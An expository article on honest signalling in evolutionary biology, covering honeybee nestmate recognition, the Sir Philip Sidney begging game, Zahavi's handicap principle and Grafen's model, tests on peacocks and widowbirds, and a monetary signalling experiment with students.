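# Honest signalling and what makes a recognition marker hard to fake

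## Signals, cues and the problem of reliability

Honest signalling is communication that a receiver can rely on even though some senders would gain by misleading it. It is studied mainly in evolutionary biology, with closely related work in economics and anthropology. An animal has to decide whom to mate with, feed, fight or admit to its group. It cannot observe what matters (health, hunger, strength, membership), so it relies on something it can observe, such as a colour, a call or a smell. People often face the same problem, as do some machines.

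Honeybees steal honey from other hives when flowers are scarce, and heavy robbing can kill a colony, so a few workers guard the hive entrance and inspect arrivals. A guard cannot check where a bee was born, so she compares the bee's odour with a stored standard of how her own colony smells (biologists call this the template). She lets the bee pass if the mismatch is small enough.

Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *En garde*, measured how well this works. At an apiary in Sheffield, they placed 960 bees, one at a time, on the entrance platforms of five hives, while an observer who did not know where each bee came from watched the guards for three minutes. The guards accepted 74% of nestmates and 59% of strangers. The researchers then put out sugar syrup at a neighbouring hive, which sent its foragers searching the area and set off a wave of robbing. Starting fifteen minutes later,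 the guards accepted only 52% of nestmates and 30% of strangers. The odour therefore helps guards tell nestmates from strangers, though less than one might have guessed, and during robbing they reject more of both. The strangers were ordinary bees, not impostors, so guards presumably let so many in because the odours of different colonies overlap.

Suppose a robber did carry the hive's own odour. She would walk in and leave with honey, her colony would prosper, and selection would spread whatever gave her that odour. With enough such robbers around, a guard would do no better by sniffing than by guessing. The same reasoning applies to any marker that gets its bearer fed, mated, spared or admitted. Yet guards still sniff and peahens still look at tails, so why has imitation not made these markers worthless?

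### The terms

The signaller is the individual that bears the trait or performs the act, and the receiver is the one that responds. A signal is more than anything that happens to influence somebody. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, sorts the cases with two questions. Did the signaller's trait evolve because of its effect on the receiver? And did the receiver's response evolve to be affected by that trait? If the answer to both is yes, the trait is a signal. If only the receiver's side evolved for the purpose, it is a cue: a predator's height warns its prey, but predators did not grow tall in order to warn anyone. If only the sender's side did, Smit calls it coercion, and his example is a push. (For people and machines, read "designed" for "evolved" where it fits.)

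A cue can turn into a signal. On the usual account of the dog's snarl, a dog had to bare its teeth to bite, and animals that noticed could get away in time. Dogs then benefited from baring their teeth without biting. The odour of honeybees began in a similar way. Vernier, Krupp and colleagues (2019) explain in *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers* that the waxy hydrocarbons on an insect's surface evolved to stop it drying out and only later took on a role in recognition. The odour is still a cue to the guards unless selection has since reshaped it because of its effect on them, which would make it a signal. Either way it is a marker, which is any signal or cue that a receiver uses to decide who an individual is or which group it belongs to.

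A signal is honest if the receiver can infer the signaller's true state or identity from it well enough to gain by responding. Honesty in this sense does not depend on sincerity. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that even if every signaller exaggerates, the signals are honest as long as receivers can still work out each signaller's quality from the strength of its signal. An individual deceives when it exaggerates more than the receiver allows for, and so passes for something better than it is.

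Fitness is an individual's success in leaving descendants or, more exactly, copies of its genes. Biologists measure costs and benefits by their effect on fitness. A set of strategies is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade it, meaning that individuals who behave differently leave fewer descendants than the rest and their strategy dies out.

Signalling lasts only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average, because receivers that lose by responding will evolve to stop responding. Students of animal behaviour once explained reliable threats by saying that they spared everyone the injuries of real fights, but Smit shows why this explanation fails. Suppose a threat always precedes an attack and every animal retreats from threats. An animal that threatens whatever its intentions then wins every contest and its descendants multiply, so the arrangement is not stable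 even though it is good for the group.

Signals can be unreliable when the signaller and the receiver have different interests. Every peacock benefits if a peahen accepts him, but she does better to accept only some. Any frog benefits if predators think it is poisonous, even if it is harmless. When both parties want the same outcome, neither gains by misleading the other, so a signal can be reliable even if it is easy to produce. Chisausky and colleagues mention mate recognition and communication between close relatives as cases where this may happen.

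### A game with two types of signaller

The simplest model of the problem has two types of signaller, one signal that either type may send, and a receiver who accepts or rejects. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised a well-known version, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which the signaller is a child, either needy or healthy, and the receiver is a parent with one portion of food to give or keep. Only the child knows whether it is needy.

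Kane and Zollman (2015) use the following payoffs in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. A fed child has fitness 1. An unfed child has fitness 1 − *a* if needy and 1 − *b* if healthy, where *a* is larger than *b* because going unfed harms a needy child more. The parent has fitness 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − *d* if it gives the food away. Begging reduces the child's fitness by *c*, while silence does not reduce it. Since parent and child share genes, each also counts the other's fitness, multiplied by their relatedness *k*.

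Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3, *d* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, and that one child in ten is needy. The parent loses 0.2 by feeding a child. Feeding a needy child returns half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the parent should do it. Feeding a healthy child returns only half of 0.3, or 0.15, so the parent should not. But the healthy child gains 0.3 from the food, which leaves it 0.2 ahead after subtracting half of the parent's loss. A needy child comes out 0.7 ahead by the same calculation. The interests of parent and child therefore conflict when the child is healthy.

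Suppose begging lowers a child's payoff by 0.4. In one possible outcome, called *separating*, the two types behave differently. The needy child begs because the food is worth 0.7 to it, while the healthy child keeps quiet because the food is worth only 0.2. The parent feeds exactly those that beg and is never wrong. Nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This works because the loss from begging lies between the food's values to the two types.

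The same cost also allows a second outcome, *pooling*, in which both types behave alike. No child begs, and the parent would ignore one that did, so begging would cost a child 0.4 and gain it nothing. The parent cannot tell which children are needy and must decide from the odds alone. Feeding a child at random costs 0.2 and returns 0.175 on average, so the parent feeds nobody. If more than one child in five were needy, it would do better to feed them all. Kane and Zollman note that some kind of pooling outcome exists whatever numbers one puts into the game. Showing that honesty would be stable once established therefore does not show that a population would ever arrive at it.

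Now suppose begging lowers a child's payoff by only 0.1. The separating equilibrium, in which only needy children beg, breaks down because a healthy child gains 0.2 from being fed and so benefits from begging too. If every child begs, parents do best to ignore begging. If parents ignore it, children do better not to beg. If only needy children beg, parents do best to respond again. As in matching pennies, the best responses form a cycle, and the only equilibrium that combines honest begging, false begging and giving is *mixed*. With these numbers, all 10 needy children out of 100 beg, 40 of the 90 healthy ones also beg, and parents feed half of those that beg. A healthy child that begs loses 0.1 and has an even chance of gaining 0.2, so it does equally well by begging or staying silent. One beggar in five is needy, the proportion at which a parent does equally well by feeding or refusing.

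Four-fifths of the begging in this population is false, but begging still carries information. It raises the chance that a child is needy from 10% to 20%, while silence guarantees that the child is healthy. But the parent gains nothing overall by listening (it would do exactly as well by never feeding anyone), so this is a borderline case of honest signalling. Kane and Zollman call this balance the hybrid equilibrium. It is only loosely stable. In their model of selection, the population moves towards this mixture of strategies and then circles it, with cheating and trust rising and falling in turn.

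Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game in which full honesty was possible, each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the versions, only a very small share of the starting populations evolved to full honesty. In a matching set of games with lower signal costs, the hybrid equilibrium evolved considerably more often. This comparison may not hold in nature, because it depends on drawing the costs and benefits evenly between 0 and 1, and real ones may be distributed differently. Still, the hybrid equilibrium is a good reason not to assume that signals are about to collapse whenever a population contains some cheats.

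### Quality and identity

A begging call is about a chick's condition, while the odour at the hive entrance is about where a bee comes from. This difference matters a great deal for imitation, but the game above does not distinguish the two, since "needy" could be replaced with "nestmate" without changing the game.

Signals of quality tend to vary in amount. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, calls them "more of" signals because the effective ones are louder, longer, bigger or brighter, and he knows of no clear case of the reverse. Before a fight, two red deer stags roar at each other, and each uses the loudness and length of the other's roaring to judge whether to go on. Markers of identity, by contrast, are typically arbitrary. If two hives swapped odours and their guards swapped templates, recognition would work as before. No odour is best for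 every bee, because the one that gets her into one hive may get her stung at the next.

An explanation of why weak stags do not roar like strong ones may therefore not apply to honeybees. A weak stag lacks something that good roaring requires, but a robber bee is as healthy as the bees she robs, and there is no obvious reason why their blend of hydrocarbons should be harder for her to make than for them. If identity markers are hard to imitate, it may have to be for other reasons.

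One advantage of identity markers is that the true bearer often benefits from being recognised. *Individual vocal recognition across taxa* gives the example of cliff swallow chicks, whose distinctive calls allow their parents to find and feed them. Where confusion is harmful, selection can favour unusual markers because they are harder to mistake for another individual's. *Selection on Coding and Regulatory Variation Maintains Individuality* proposes this explanation for the varied proteins in the scent marks of house mice. Biologists had widely regarded such individuality as a by-product of other processes, and therefore as a cue.

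The same trait can serve both purposes. A female golden-collared manakin, a small tropical bird, can recognise a male's species and sex from his plumage and courtship dance. Beecher observes that she then decides whether to mate with him or keep looking based on how bright his plumage is and how skilfully he dances.

### Three meanings of "hard to fake"

The natural answer to the question about the hive is that reliable markers are the ones that are hard to fake. "Hard to fake" describes at least three situations.

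Sometimes a faker cannot produce the marker at all. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of a spider that shakes its web at a rival. How far the web moves depends on the spider's weight, so a light spider cannot shake it as far as a heavy one. With identity markers, an outsider may be physically able to produce the marker but not know what it is, as with a password.

Sometimes a faker can produce the marker but ends up worse off, even if it fools every receiver. A well-fed nestling can beg, for example, but if begging attracts predators, the extra food may not be worth the danger to a chick that is barely hungry.

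Sometimes a faker can produce the marker easily but gets found out. In the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, broken dark patterns on the face are associated with fighting ability and probably take very little energy to grow. A weak wasp with a strong wasp's face meets more aggression from other wasps, and this aggression is the penalty for bluffing.

These situations call for different evidence, and each can break down in a different way. A marker that fakers cannot produce is reliable until they acquire the missing equipment or learn the password. A marker that they could produce but would not benefit from faking is reliable until faking becomes less of a burden or its reward grows. A marker that relies on detection depends on receivers continuing to check it. An experimenter who gave such a marker to an animal that had not earned it would expect no penalty until other animals were around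 to test it.

The boundaries are disputed. A stag's deep roar seems impossible to fake, because depth goes with neck length and neck length with body size. But Chisausky and colleagues object that a stag could in principle grow a disproportionately long neck and sound bigger than he is. They think stags don't do this because such a neck would harm them too much in other ways. They would reserve the label "unfakable" for signals that display the quality the receiver cares about, as a difficult dance displays agility. They would class most other supposed examples as signals that could be faked, but where faking would do the signaller more harm than good. They also treat punishment by other animals as another disadvantage of deceit.

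Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, do not count physical constraints or punishment as support for the biologist Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals must be costly to be reliable. They also complain that the labels keep changing. Maynard Smith, for example, first called unfakeable signals "revealing handicaps" and later called them "indices". Much of the long argument over honest signalling arises because writers mean different things by "hard to fake". Two biologists can agree on the facts about deer while one says that cost keeps the stag's roar honest and the other says that anatomy does.

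## The handicap principle and Grafen's model

Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli conservation biologist, introduced to biology the claim that signals stay honest because they handicap the signaller. He wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. Charles Darwin had proposed that such ornaments spread because females like them, but he did not explain why females like them. The geneticist R. A. Fisher added that once a preference exists, for whatever reason, a choosy female's sons inherit the ornament that other females like, so the preference and the ornament can grow together. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) looked for a reason for a female to prefer the ornament even if other females did not.

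### Zahavi's argument

His argument has four premises.

1. Females gain by mating with males of high quality, but they cannot observe quality directly, and males gain by seeming better than they are.
2. A conspicuous ornament lowers its bearer's chance of survival. A long train, for example, makes it harder for a peacock to escape from predators.
3. A male who carries the ornament and is still alive has therefore passed a test, and the bigger the ornament, the harder the test.
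4. A female who chooses by the ornament gets a tested mate. She and her offspring also bear part of the handicap, so her preference pays only if the gain in quality is larger.

Darwin had thought that ornaments evolve despite lowering survival, but Zahavi concluded that they are useful to females only because they lower it.

To see how the test would work, suppose half of young males are strong and half are weak. Without an ornament, 90% of the strong males and 50% of the weak ones survive to breed. With the ornament, the figures fall to 80% and 20%. A female who picks an unornamented survivor gets a strong male 64% of the time, and one who picks an ornamented survivor gets a strong male 80% of the time. The ornament is informative even though strong and weak males grow the same one, because more of the weak males die of it.

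### The early objections

John Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that the female's sons inherit the handicap along with the quality. If sons in the example inherit both, those of ornamented fathers survive 68% of the time and those of plain fathers 76%, so the choosy female picks better fathers but has sons who survive less well. If the ornament killed every weak male, however, her sons would survive 80% of the time, more often than the sons of plain fathers. Because the result depends on the numbers, a verbal argument cannot settle the question.

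Penn and Számadó recount that the first mathematical models contradicted Zahavi's idea. In one, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Maynard Smith tried a more favourable version, in which daughters inherited their father's quality without his ornament, but it failed too. Richard Dawkins argued that if costs were valued for their own sake, selection ought to favour males with one leg and one eye, which he considered absurd.

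Zahavi replied in *The Cost of Honesty* (1977) that these models, in which a male grows the ornament regardless of his condition, were too simple. He suggested that real males adjust their ornaments to their condition, and that an ornament of a given size harms a male less if he is in good condition. He added that handicaps of this kind could work while doing very little harm.

Unlike the 1975 theory, this one did not rely on weak males dying of their ornaments, because a weak male would do best to grow a small one. But Zahavi did not present it as a replacement, and he later made the stronger claim that signals must be *wasteful*, since only an individual with plenty to spare can safely waste anything. He proposed that signals evolve by "signal selection", a process that favours waste where natural selection favours efficiency, and he extended the principle to all communication, including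 that between the cells of a single body. Requiring waste is less demanding in one respect, because an inefficient signal need not shorten anybody's life. The theory is far more ambitious as an explanation, however, and Penn and Számadó point out that Zahavi never explained how a process that favours waste would work.

### Grafen's model

For fifteen years most theorists treated the handicap principle as a mistake, until the biologist Alan Grafen changed that with a model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In the model, each male has a true quality *q* that he cannot alter, and he chooses how strongly to signal, *a*. Females observe *a* and infer a quality *p* from it. A male's strategy is a rule that sets a signal strength for each quality he might have, and a female's strategy is a rule that sets an inferred quality for each signal strength she might see.

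Grafen assumed that signalling more strongly lowers a male's fitness if nothing else changes, and that he gains when females judge his quality to be higher. He also assumed that a little extra signalling lowers a better male's fitness by less, relative to what he gains from being judged slightly better. From these assumptions he proved that there is a pair of rules, one for how males signal and one for how females interpret the signals, such that neither sex can gain by changing its own rule. Under these rules, better males signal more strongly and females infer every male's quality correctly.

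Grafen then argued the converse. If a signalling system is stable and better males signal more, females must be inferring quality correctly, or they would do better with another rule. A male who signalled more strongly would seem better to females, so if he doesn't, the extra signalling must cost him at least as much as he would gain. Since better males do signal more, the extra signalling must cost them less. Grafen concluded that honest signals must be costly, and costlier for worse males. This second result made the handicap principle look like a general law of signalling.

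### A worked example

Grafen's own example gives a male the fitness

*w* = *p*^*r* · *q*^*a*.

Here *q*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the male's chance of survival if he signals at the minimum strength, *a* = 1. Stronger signalling lowers that chance to *q*^*a*. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to *p*^*r*, where the constant *r* measures how fussy females are.

Suppose that raising *a* from 1 to 2 impresses females enough to multiply *p*^*r* by 1.5. The same step multiplies the male's survival by *q*. A male with *q* = 0.9 multiplies his fitness by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and should signal more strongly. A male with *q* = 0.5 multiplies his fitness by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so exaggerating loses him a quarter of his fitness even though females believe him.

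In this example, the step's effect on a male's fitness depends on the proportion of his chance of survival that he loses. A very weak male with *q* = 0.2 goes from a 20% chance of survival to 4%, a drop of 16 percentage points, while the male with *q* = 0.5 drops by 25 points. The very weak male still does worse from the step, because it multiplies his fitness by only 0.3. A loss of survival and a gain in mates do not simply add up, and Hurd reports that the biologist Tom Getty criticised Grafen's model, and others like it, for assuming that they do. The criticism does not apply to this example, which multiplies survival by mating success.

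To find the stable rules, take logarithms, so that a male's fitness becomes *r* ln *p* + *a* ln *q*. At the stable point, a slight increase in *a* adds exactly as much to the first term as it takes from the second, for every male, when females judge him correctly. Solving for the signal gives

*a* = 1 − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*₀),

where *q*₀ is the quality of the worst male in the population. With *r* = 3 and *q*₀ = 0.2, the results for three males are as follows.

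| True quality *q* | Signal strength *a* | Chance of survival *q*^*a* | Mating success *p*³ | Fitness *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 | 0.512 | 0.109 |

If the middle male copied the best male's signal, females would take him for the best, but his chance of survival would fall below 1% and his fitness would drop from 0.011 to about 0.004. If the best male copied the middle male's weaker signal, his chance of survival would more than double, but he would lose about half his fitness because females would underrate him.

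Honest signalling cuts the best male's chance of survival from 80% to 21%, and the middle male survives less often than the worst, who signals only at the minimum level. How much signalling reduces survival depends surprisingly strongly on the quality of the worst male. Each male has to signal just strongly enough that a slightly worse male would not gain by copying him, so adding lower levels of quality raises the signals of every male above them. If the worst male had a quality of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the best male's chance of survival would be about 11%.

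Grafen also took up Maynard Smith's objection. In a second version of the model, females care about a male's chance of survival, which signalling reduces, so his handicap harms them too. The stable signals are weaker in this version. The best male in the table would signal at about 4.4 instead of 6.9, and the three males would survive 20%, 27% and 37% of the time, in order of quality.

Many of Zahavi's critics were persuaded. Maynard Smith apologised to him publicly at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins revised his verdict in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. But the answer to the objection about sons was incomplete. These models contain no genetics. Grafen published a genetic model alongside them, but Penn and Számadó note that in that model the environment determines a male's quality, so sons cannot inherit it. They also cite a later model by the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry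 Samuelson, which had an honest equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the males' signals.

### Does waste keep the signals honest?

Grafen presented his results as a vindication of Zahavi, including Zahavi's emphasis on waste. He wrote, "The signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer," but corrected himself in the next sentence, saying that the signal reduces one component of fitness while another component more than makes up for the loss.

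Penn and Számadó think the correction shows that Grafen proved Zahavi's 1977 theory and mistook it for the handicap principle. Every male in the model signals at the strength that maximises his fitness, so in their view he is making an efficient investment. Females can tell the males apart because males of different quality invest different amounts. The two ideas were easy to confuse because Zahavi used one word for both. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agrees that Zahavi applied the word to several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian reasoning.

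A small change to the worked case supports the diagnosis. Suppose that raising *a* from 1 to 2 multiplied every male's survival by 0.7, whatever his quality. The signal would still be costly, but with *p*^*r* multiplied by 1.5, every male would gain 5% by raising *a*. If the factor were 0.6, every male would lose 10% and none would raise it. Either way, females could not use the signal to tell good males from bad. Grafen himself wrote that the signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males.

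As a group, the males in Grafen's model do waste something, although each male gains more from his signal than he loses in survival. If they all halved their extra signalling, females could adjust their standard and judge just as accurately, and more males would survive. But any one male would then gain by signalling more strongly again.

A signal does not have to be wasteful to be informative. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* that rich people display their wealth by squandering it. Penn and Számadó object that the rich could show it just as well by buying useful things that the poor cannot afford.

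They also argue that the positive cost in Grafen's model comes from his added assumption that the worst males incur no cost. Later proofs have shown that a cost to honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Biernaskie (2018), which Grafen co-authored, extended his approach to signals that have effectively no cost.

Their conclusion that biologists should abandon the handicap principle is partly about terminology. Hurd writes that Grafen's models still have wide support among researchers in the field but that Zahavi's more sweeping claims do not. Anyone who uses "handicap" only for what Grafen modelled can accept most of the criticism and keep the word.

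### Tests on widowbirds and peacocks

Checking whether males with larger ornaments die younger would not test these ideas, because in the table above the male with the strongest signal survives about as often as the one with the weakest. *Darwin Versus Wallace* makes the related complaint that one could read a positive, a negative or no relation between an ornament and health as support for the handicap hypothesis. Experiments that alter the ornament avoid some of this difficulty.

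The classic experiment is Malte Andersson's, published in 1982 as *Female Choice Selects for Extreme Tail Length in a Widowbird*. He studied an African widowbird whose males grow very long tails for the breeding season. Andersson shortened the tails of some males and lengthened those of others, and the males with lengthened tails attracted more females. Because he decided which males got long tails, the females were responding to the tails and not to some other advantage of naturally long-tailed males.

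Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that this result is direct evidence against the handicap principle, because it shows that a large ornament is a beneficial investment. That conclusion is too strong, since Zahavi also expected females to prefer larger ornaments, and an ornament can help a male mate while greatly reducing his chance of survival. The males had not had to grow the extra length, and the number of females a male attracts in one season is only part of his lifetime fitness. The experiment therefore shows that a long tail helps a male attract females, but not how much growing and carrying one harms him.

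Studies of peacocks have tried to measure that handicap. Graham Askew, a biologist at the University of Leeds, filmed take-offs with high-speed cameras. ZME Science reports that he filmed five males before and after cutting off their trains, to mimic the natural moult. According to the University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014), the birds developed the same power over the first two wing beats with and without the train, even though the train doubled their drag. Drag matters little to a bird just leaving the ground. The World Science Festival's *The Peacock’s Tail Isn’t Such A Drag After All* (2014) estimates that it accounts for about 0.1% of take-off power.

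Comparing each bird with itself is the great strength of this design, because it removes differences in quality between birds. But the study tested only five birds, and the two wing beats it measured are a small part of escaping from a leopard. Peacocks also use about 3% of their daily energy budget to grow their trains, and Askew told HuffPost that a train might make a bird less manoeuvrable or easier for predators to see.

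Peacocks walk more than they fly. In *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016) measured how much energy they use when walking. The researchers put peacocks on a treadmill inside a sealed box and calculated energy use from the oxygen the birds consumed and the carbon dioxide they produced. They tested ten males in May, with trains 1.5 metres long, and nine of the same males in November, when the new feathers did not yet extend beyond the body. Based on fitted curves, walking at 0.75 metres per second used about 20.6 watts with the full train and 23.4 watts without it. The birds' strides did not differ between the seasons.

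A train is unlikely to make walking easier, and peacocks differ between May and November in more than their feathers. Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that hormones may build up muscle in the breeding season. Such changes could hide any extra energy needed to carry the train, and building the muscle could itself take a lot of energy. The study shows that a peacock in breeding condition does not use more energy to walk, but it cannot isolate the effect of the train.

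Other studies have reported similar results. McCullough and Tobalske (2013) found that the long forked horn of the giant rhinoceros beetle adds less than 3% to the force needed for flight, even in the largest males. A literature review in *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* found no evidence that a full train raises a peacock's risk of being eaten. Among males with full trains in one feral population, those that predators caught tended to have relatively small trains. This finding does not show that long trains are harmless, since stronger males may both grow longer trains and escape more often.

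Together, these studies count against Zahavi's original description of the peacock. He thought the train clearly harmed survival and probably hindered everyday movement. The studies are weaker evidence about Grafen's model. None of them followed males of equal quality, with ornaments of different sizes, through their whole lives. Nor did any give weak males the ornaments of strong ones to find out whether they suffered more, which is the comparison the model depends on.

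## Unequal costs of faking

A game can include the assumption that a weak bird would suffer more than a strong one from the same ornament, though this is hard to measure in real birds. The two types of signaller in the earlier game can be called true bearers and fakers. A true bearer is whatever the receiver wants to accept, such as a healthy mate, a hungry chick or a nestmate. A faker is anyone else who would like to be accepted. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to either type, and the receiver accepts exactly those who signal.

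### The condition for honesty

If signalling costs a faker more than 10, it loses even when it fools the receiver, so it does better to keep quiet. If signalling costs a true bearer less than 10, it does better to signal. The signal separates the two types when both of these hold, or

*t* < *V* < *f*,

where *V* is the value of acceptance, *t* is the cost to a true bearer and *f* is the cost to a faker. Both costs are differences from what the individual would have had by staying silent.

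| Cost to true bearer | Cost to faker | True bearer's net gain | Faker's net gain | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | −2 | True bearers only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | True bearers only |
| −1 (a gain) | 12 | 11 | −2 | True bearers only |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Neither |

A faker would lose 2 in each of the first three rows, so honesty is equally secure whether true bearers have a cost of 3, have no cost or gain from the signal itself. In the fourth row the cost is high for everyone and the signal is useless. The cost that honest signallers actually bear, which biologists call the equilibrium cost, therefore does not determine whether the signal is honest. A higher cost for fakers is not enough either, because if the cost were 3 for true bearers and 8 for fakers, both would still gain by signalling.

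Hurd (1995) and Számadó (1999) derived conditions of this kind for games with a small number of distinct signals and responses. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) then constructed equilibria for Grafen's mating game and a well-known begging game in which honest signalling has no cost, although signaller and receiver have conflicting interests. They concluded that tests of the theory should not focus on equilibrium cost. The relevant figure is the 12, which nobody incurs if everyone is honest.

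The 12 can stand for things such as danger, punishment by other animals, or a physical inability to produce the signal, which is in effect an unlimited cost.

The biologist Charles Godfray's begging game, published in 1991, shows that the costs need not differ. The same is true of the Sir Philip Sidney game, where begging cost every child 0.4 but only a needy child gained more than that from being fed. The general condition is that a true bearer gains more from acceptance than the signal costs it, while a faker gains less than the signal costs the faker.

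If begging costs every chick the same, that cost deters well-fed chicks only if it exceeds what the food is worth to them, and hungry chicks, which beg honestly, then bear it too. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) make a similar point about the classic begging models in *One problem, too many solutions*. Those models predict one particular cost of honest begging, but the prediction holds only if a signal's cost does not depend on the chick's condition.

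Unequal benefits are a natural explanation for signals of need, because a well-fed chick by definition gains less from food. They are a less promising explanation for markers of identity, since a robber bee may gain as much from entering a hive as the bees that live there.

### Signals of any strength

Many signals vary continuously. A chick, for example, can beg a little or a lot. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) worked out what honesty requires for such signals. In their model, a signaller of quality *q* asks for an amount *z* of some resource. If the receiver knew *q*, it would choose to give an amount *ẑ*, but the signaller would usually like more. The signaller's fitness is *B* + *T*, where *B* is the benefit of receiving *z* and *T* is the sum of all other effects that asking for *z* has on its fitness.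 Most writers call *T* a cost function, but Számadó and colleagues call it a trade-off function because it can raise fitness as well as lower it.

Signalling is honest and stable if every signaller does best by asking for exactly *ẑ*. To find which functions achieve this, they described *B* and *T* near *ẑ* by their height, slope and curvature (a Taylor series). The result is

*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′ · (*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + *ε*) · (*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

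Here *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit at *ẑ*, and *ε* is any positive number.

Suppose a chick's benefit from *z* units of food is 10*z* − *z*², which peaks at 5 units, but its parent does best to give it 3. At 3 units the benefit is still rising at a rate of 4 per unit, so the chick would gain by asking for more. The first-order term, −*B*′ · (*z* − *ẑ*), cancels this gain by making *T* fall at the same rate. The chick then gains nothing from a tiny exaggeration or understatement.

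The second-order term makes the honest request a maximum of the chick's fitness rather than a minimum. If *ε* is 1, a chick that asks for 4 units gains 3 in benefit but loses 4 through *T*. A chick that asks for 2 units loses 5 in benefit and recovers only 4 through *T*. Each ends up 1 worse off than if it had asked for 3 units.

The remaining term, *D*(*q*), is the fitness an honest signaller loses or gains. It adds the same amount to the chick's fitness whatever the chick asks for, so it doesn't affect which request is best. The chick would still ask for 3 units if *D* were −12, 0 or 5. Számadó and colleagues plot a solution in which *D* rises and falls in waves as quality increases. They don't think it is realistic, but it shows that honesty places no restriction on this term.

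When survival and mating success are multiplied, as in Grafen's model, the terms are no longer independent. For signalling to be honest, asking for slightly more must then lower *T* by the same percentage as it raises *B*, so the required slope depends on *D*. There are still equilibria in which honest signallers lose nothing, or benefit.

It is less clear how well this applies to real animals. A silent chick presumably bears no cost. If the honest request also has no cost, and *T* is falling as the request passes 3 units, then *T* must be above zero just below 3. Asking for slightly less than 3 units must therefore benefit the chick apart from the food. This is possible, since feathers that attract mates may also keep a bird warm, but it is a substantial assumption about the signal. Grafen and Godfray ruled it out by assuming that stronger signals always cost more and that the worst signallers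 bear no cost. If a signal fits those assumptions, honest signallers will still bear a cost.

### A test with money

Experimenters can set the cost of a signal in a game played by students, which they cannot do with animals. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game over 12 laboratory sessions. In each round, half of the players were signallers, and the computer made half of these high-quality and the rest low-quality. Each signaller sent one of two meaningless signs to a receiver, who could not see the signaller's quality and decided whether to give the signaller a resource. A signaller who got the resource won 1,200 forints, and a receiver won the same amount by giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one.

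The researchers varied the prices of the signs in two ways. In some games, both signs cost a player the same. In others, one sign cost every signaller 1,500 forints more than the other, a difference larger than the prize. In the rest, the more expensive sign cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more but high-quality signallers only 200 more. Separately, the researchers varied whether high-quality signallers who used the more expensive sign paid 100 forints, paid nothing or received 100. Combining the two variations gave nine treatments. Each group played three of them, for 20 rounds each, and players changed roles between rounds.

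If a signal stays honest because of the cost to honest signallers, the second manipulation should affect its honesty, but if the condition derived above is correct, only the first should.

| Treatments | Honest signals | Responses that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs cost the same | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Dearer sign costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% | 51% | 52% |
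| Dearer sign costs low quality 1,500 more, high quality 200 more | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High-quality signallers receive 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High-quality signallers pay nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| High-quality signallers pay 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The differences between the first three rows are large and statistically clear, while those between the last three are small enough to be due to chance. The incentives also matched the theory. Where the extra price differed by type, receivers gave the resource in response to 80% of the more expensive signs and 36% of the cheaper ones, so sending the more expensive sign was worth about 530 forints on average. It cost a high-quality player an extra 200 forints and would have cost a low-quality player an extra 1,500.

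Receivers succeeded only 58% of the time, though, compared with the 50% they would have achieved by guessing. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality signallers were using the cheaper sign, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers were using the more expensive one. Most of the remaining trouble therefore came from high-quality signallers who didn't use the more expensive sign, rather than from fakers. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few to learn the game, especially when the profitable choice was counterintuitive, and that some players preferred telling the truth. That preference might explain why high-quality players sometimes used the more expensive sign even when it cost everyone 1,500 more and was bound to lose them money.

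Even at a "negative cost", honest signalling meant giving up money. High-quality players who received 100 forints for the more expensive sign would have received 300 for the cheaper one. They gave up the same 200 forints in every treatment where prices differed by type. The experiment shows that it makes no difference whether honest signallers end up with more or less money than they started with. It did not test the cases in the second and third rows of the first table, where a true bearer gives up nothing by signalling.

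### Partly honest signals

Now suppose the marker costs a faker only 4 and a true bearer 1, while acceptance is still worth 10. Complete honesty is impossible because fakers would gain 6, but the population can settle around a hybrid equilibrium, as it did when begging had a low cost.

Potential fakers are indifferent between signalling and not signalling if receivers accept 40% of signallers. True bearers then expect to gain 4 and lose only 1 by signalling, so they all signal. Suppose a receiver loses as much by accepting a faker as it gains by accepting a true bearer. It is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting a signaller when half of the signallers are genuine. In a population of 20 true bearers and 80 potential fakers, this happens when 20 of the potential fakers signal.

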